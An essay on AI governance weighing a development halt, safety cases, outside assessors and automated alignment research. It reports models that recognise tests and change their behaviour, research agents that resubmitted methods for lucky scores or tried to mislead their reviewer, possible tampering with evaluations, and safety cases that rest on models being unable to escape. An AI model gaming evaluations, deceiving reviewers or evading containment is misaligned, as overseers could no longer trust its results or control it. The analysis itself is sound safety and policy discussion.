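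The halt is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. The conditions for lifting it might include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, expert agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. One internationally monitored project might then proceed carefully. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

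*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book into separate claims. It finds that they argue much more fully for the danger than for the claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that one should be enacted now.

### How long the halt might survive

Scher and colleagues accept that a country outside the agreement, or a secret state project inside it, might bring the halt to an end. Suppose there is a 3% chance of this each year, which is an invented figure. The chance that the halt survives 20 years is then

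0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or about 54%. The result is very sensitive to the yearly rate:

| Chance of failing each year | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

The real rate would probably change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as training became cheaper.

A halt succeeds if researchers solve alignment before it fails. If they have a chance *s* of doing so each year, and the halt has a chance *f* of failing each year, the chance that they finish in time is roughly

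*s*/(*s* + *f*)

When the pace of research, *s*, and the halt's failure rate are both 3%, the chance of success is one half. Doubling *s* to 6% raises the chance to two-thirds, and so does halving the halt's failure rate to 1.5%. But if nobody does any research, *s* is 0 and so is the chance of success, however reliable the inspectors are.

The same formula shows why researchers might want a halt. Suppose that without a halt, there is a 30% chance each year that someone builds superintelligence. Researchers with a 3% chance of solving alignment each year would then finish first only about 9% of the time.

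### What developers would have to prove

Many campaigners would let developers carry on once they had proved their systems safe, but a regulator enforcing that rule would need to know what counts as proof. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member complained that the American government had in effect begun licensing powerful models in June 2026, although nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to show. The writer expected the government to keep refusing approval until it had a standard.

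Developers have not supplied one either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

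OpenAI's proposed limits would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that developers' scores are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, so a regulator could hardly enforce a limit based on them.

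Measuring safety is harder still. Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous once, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests found. But a model that passes every test may occasionally fail later, and one failure could be enough for a takeover. After *n* independent tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests would therefore be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

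This calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. According to the press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a government-commissioned review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, some models can now tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Millions of tests without a failure might show only that such a model behaves well when it recognises a test.

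Tests also miss problems that nobody has thought of. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described letting some staff use a model built for long tasks, which failed in new ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn, but only from failures that people survive.

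### Safety cases

Other dangerous industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to explain why its evidence shows that the system is safe, so a critic can look for the weakest step in the argument.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any such training of a frontier model continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

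Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a colleague of the training team writes a report attacking the team's argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, according to 卜's Chinese account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. Developers should also track whether models notice they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or their public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

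Asking a company for a safety case is much better than asking it to promise to be careful. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) OpenAI wrote that it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach. A safety case based on such restrictions rests mostly on evidence that a model can't get out, or that someone would notice if it did. It includes much less evidence about how the model would behave if it got out. This may be good enough for today's models, but the case gets weaker as models become better at breaking out, and it would be very weak for a superintelligence. A stronger case would need alignment methods that nobody has yet.

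### Relying on independent assessors

Most people who worry about AI can't judge whether a safety case is sound, and neither can most legislators. They have to rely on experts who don't work for the developer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that employ such experts: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims:

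- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim matters most. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use would prove very little.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These protections are useful, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read internal staff messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be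 enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

A company could use outside assessments and safety cases to satisfy the public without becoming much safer. It could invite respected assessors but give them narrow questions, or publish a long safety case but withhold the evidence that matters. It could also train its models specifically to pass safety tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer might unintentionally produce a similar result by rewarding a model for good test scores until it learned to recognise the tests.

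Campaigners should therefore ask for more than "independent testing". They could demand that assessors keep some tests secret, speak freely to staff and get their funding from someone other than the developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body to write safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The rules on who assesses developers, and how, may depend on whether anyone outside the industry is paying attention.

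### The case for putting technical work first

Regulators can't require a safety method that nobody has invented. If researchers invented a cheap one that worked, most developers would probably adopt it without a public campaign, because customers don't want AI systems that lie to them or exceed their instructions. On this view, money spent on awareness would do more good if it were spent on research.

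The argument becomes stronger if AI can do much of that research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study of this using ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small models in runs of about half an hour and shared the results.

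Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

If a model resisted 60% of attacks before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores from three to five tests, which is zero if any one of them is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest. This mattered because when agents trained for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A law that required models to pass one named test could easily lead to the same narrow improvement.

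The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, each with up to eight hours to work on one failure. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

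The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study still suggests that AI can speed up some alignment research a great deal. In the earlier formula, if automation raised *s* from 3% to 12% while the halt's failure rate stayed at 3%, the chance of solving alignment in time would rise from 50% to 80%.

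That assumes automation speeds up the research that matters most. Chen and colleagues studied failures that existing tests can measure, and they say their results may not apply to research that is hard to check. If a failure were new, the agents would have no test score to improve. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead its reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursues high scores more strongly could tamper with the evaluation itself.

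*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an even worse possible outcome, in which automated researchers make systematic mistakes on questions that people can't easily check, leaving everyone confident that an unsafe system is aligned. This could happen even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble", partly because AI capable enough to solve the hardest problems might itself be dangerous.

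Agents could continue this kind of automated research during a halt unless the research ban covered it, because each of the half-hour experiments used less than a thousandth of the operations that would require approval under MIRI's agreement. But Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The Anthropic study suggests there may not be much time left to do that.

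### When safety costs something

Developers may leave a good safety method unused if it is expensive, and even inexpensive methods can go unused. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and American law required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Wearing one cost almost nothing, but only about 14% of Americans did so in the early 1980s, before states began requiring it.

AI safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, a developer spending $10 billion a year to run its models would spend another $2 billion on monitoring, and a rival without monitoring could charge less or build a larger model. OpenAI adopted the monitoring without any law requiring it, so cost doesn't always prevent caution. But it did so after its agents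 had attacked another company, and a safeguard against a disaster that has never happened would be harder to justify to investors.

Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such rules would protect careful developers from less careful rivals and guarantee a market for technical researchers' methods. But a requirement adopted too early could commit every developer to a method that doesn't work.

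### Which dangers need which kind of work

| Danger | What technical work can do alone | What outside pressure can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A known flaw annoys customers | Remove most of it, since developers want the fix | Add little |
| A developer skips a good test to save time | Little | Remove most of it by making the test compulsory |
| A few people use an obedient superintelligence to seize power | Little, and it may make this easier | Reduce it through laws and shared control |
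| A good safeguard is too expensive | Lower the cost | Make developers pay the present cost |
| Nobody can tell whether a system is safe | Invent better tests | Get assessors the access to run them |
| Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence | Solve it, if there is enough time | Postpone the danger |

In practice, the last three dangers need both technical work and outside pressure. Researchers have to develop the better tests and alignment methods, but they need outside pressure to get more time and to force companies to open their records. Some technical work also directly supports political measures. For example, a chip whose use could be verified would make a halt easier to check and so less likely to fail.

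Solving alignment would not remove the danger of a seizure of power. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present path, between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence. If it were aligned with their wishes, everyone else would depend on laws already in place to restrain those people.
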